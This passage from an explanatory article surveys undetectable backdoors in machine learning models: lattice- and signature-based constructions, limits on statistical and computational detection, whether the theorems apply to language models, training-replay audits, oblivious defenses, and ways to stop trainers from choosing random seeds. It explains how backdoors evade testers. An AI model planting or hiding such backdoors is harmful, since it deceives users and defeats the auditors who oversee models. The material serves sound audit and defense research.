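A tester with unlimited computing power could find z by trying all 2ⁿ possibilities, but this would be little evidence of a backdoor, because an honestly drawn matrix almost always has such lists too. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one of them. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody else can find a comparable list efficiently.

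The theorem requires three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random numbers from a normal distribution, shrinks the input and stays fixed during training.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

Large language models do not normally meet these conditions, because training changes all their layers. This backdoor is also more limited than the signature-based one. It makes the model treat two different inputs as alike, which could help an attacker get past a recognition system, but it does not let the attacker choose the model's output.

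The guarantee bounds the total variation distance, which is the largest difference any test can achieve between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. The bound is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If m is a ten-thousandth of n, that is about 1 percent, so a tester who is equally likely to receive an honest or a backdoored model would judge correctly at most about 50.5 percent of the time.

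This small advantage is still not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a quick test that comes close to the limit. It adds up the squares of A's entries, which tend to be slightly smaller in a backdoored matrix. The statistical guarantee therefore covers more powerful testers than the computational one but allows them a larger advantage.

The paper's demonstration uses a network that processes small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. By the paper's formulas, planting the backdoor lowers the expected sum of squares by about 0.4 standard deviations, so the quick test alone would be right about 58 percent of the time. The demonstration shows that the backdoor can work in a usable network, but this one is too small for the theorem to guarantee much secrecy.

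In another experiment, with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted list made Az about 200 million times smaller than the best of three search algorithms could. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee no longer holds at such extreme settings, although efficient tests might still fail to detect the backdoor.

### What a bitwise replay would reveal

If honest runs match bit for bit, a replay with clean tools exposes the signature backdoor. The rebuilt model lacks the signature checker, so its weights or structure differ from the released model's. The auditor can detect this difference without knowing what the extra parts do. But if the replay uses the same altered training program, the program can add the checker again, and the two models will then match.

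The white-box backdoors are harder to expose because the attacker tampers with the model's random weights before training starts. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that a client could demand proof that the trainer ran exactly the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model. Rerunning the training from a file of the attacker's random weights will also reproduce that model.

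The replay is much more informative if the record contains a short seed and the auditor uses an independent copy of a standard generator to turn it into weights. Suppose a cosine network has 100 hidden neurons, and the backdoor works only if every gᵢ · s is within 0.01 of a half-integer. For a fixed s, a random gᵢ meets this condition about 2 percent of the time, so all 100 meet it with probability 0.02¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. There are only about 10⁷⁷ 256-bit seeds, so almost certainly none of them produces the weights the attacker needs, and the auditor would see a mismatch before the first training step.

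If both sides use the same altered generator, however, it can produce the attacker's weights for both. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a precedent in cryptography, the backdoor in the standard random number generator Dual EC DRBG. An auditor should therefore reimplement the generator from its published definition. For a counter-based generator like the one used for Open-1B, this should take far less work than writing a second library for all of training.

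### Do the theorems apply to large language models?

One could object that these theorems show only that undetectable backdoors exist, and give no reason to think they are common or easy to plant in large language models. This objection is strong for auditors who have the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 proof relies on knowing the random distribution that weights without a backdoor come from. No such distribution is known for the weights of a trained model, so it is unclear even what the backdoored weights would have to resemble.

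A backdoor hidden in the starting weights would also have to survive training, which changes every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive it.

Researchers have proposed other constructions for language models, with different drawbacks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes one that builds cryptographic operations into a model's weights. Someone with the weights cannot efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, but may be able to tell that the model has been altered. Another construction achieves white-box undetectability by scrambling the whole model with indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the honest models in this construction must also contain scrambled programs, so they hardly resemble ordinary models.

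*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a further obstacle for attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by repeating the training. If the rule is cryptographically hard to learn, training cannot learn it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was hard.

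This result is less reassuring for someone auditing a toolchain. The defender needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor rarely has, and the proof is about working out the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof also does not cover direct changes to the weights or the random numbers, which an attacker who controls the tools can make.

The reply is weakest for customers who can only query a model. In principle, the signature construction works for any model, including a language model, so no set of answers can show that a model has no backdoor. Whether to worry about one depends on other evidence, such as who had access to training and what they could gain from a backdoor.

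### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defenses do not require detecting the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares these defenses to hand washing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

Suppose a program f should multiply whole numbers by 7 and keep the last three digits, but an attacker has corrupted its answers for 1 percent of the numbers from 0 to 999. To find the answer for 123 safely, a user picks a random number u and computes f(123 + u) − f(u), keeping only the last three digits at each step. If u is 500, the correct answers are f(623) = 361 and f(500) = 500. The difference is −139, which wraps around to 861, the right answer for 123.

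Each of the two queries is a random number on its own, so the attacker cannot target them. The two answers are both correct at least 98 percent of the time. Repeating the calculation with other values of u and taking the most common result makes an error extremely unlikely. The method works without the user learning whether 123 was among the corrupted inputs.

This works because the right answers follow a simple rule that connects different inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. Even the basic method for linear functions needs a very accurate model. With 1,000 input features, the original model must be accurate to 1/20,000 on most inputs for the method to guarantee an error of at most 1 on every input.

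Nobody knows a comparable rule for a language model's correct answers. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that no efficient defense is possible for classes of functions rich enough to hide how a program works, even when the attacker must use a randomly chosen trigger.

Clifford and colleagues suggested using random noise to expose triggers. Noise can also neutralize some triggers, but not if the attacker has corrupted the answers to all the nearby inputs too. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. The signature checker never finds a valid signature on ordinary inputs, so in most natural versions its weights receive a gradient of zero and do not change.

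An auditor who has rebuilt the model with trusted tools can simply use the rebuild instead of the original. This discards anything the original toolchain added, even if nobody can detect it. The auditor still has to trust the data and the new tools, and the rebuild has to perform well enough to replace the original.

### Random numbers the trainer cannot choose

The white-box backdoors require the trainer to control the random numbers, so another defense is to remove that control. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove they are random, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest.

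NIST, the US standards agency, already runs a public service that publishes 512 random bits every minute, according to *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025). Users who do not trust NIST can combine its bits with those from other sources. The result is random if at least one source is random and nobody can choose their bits after seeing the others.

It also matters when the seed is set. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the seed comes from the latest block of a blockchain, so the trainer cannot know it in advance. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the training data, which is less strict because a trainer who dislikes the result can change a comma in the data and get another seed.

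A trainer who tried many seeds would not get the cosine backdoor, as the calculation above shows, but could pick a favorable model from the ordinary variation between seeds. For example, BERT's bias correlation varies enough that the most biased of 20 runs would typically be about 0.2 above the average, and every step of that run would pass a replay.

To prevent this, the trainer could publish a hash of the data, code and settings, then take the seed from a public source. The trainer would also have to account for every hash published this way. Otherwise they could publish hashes for 20 slightly different versions and release only the model they liked best.

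Generating the starting weights from the seed takes far less computation than training, so an auditor can check them easily. This check is enough to expose the backdoor in the cosine networks, because their random layer never changes. In a language model, training changes all the weights, so the auditor also has to establish that the released model came from those starting weights, which still requires replaying the training.
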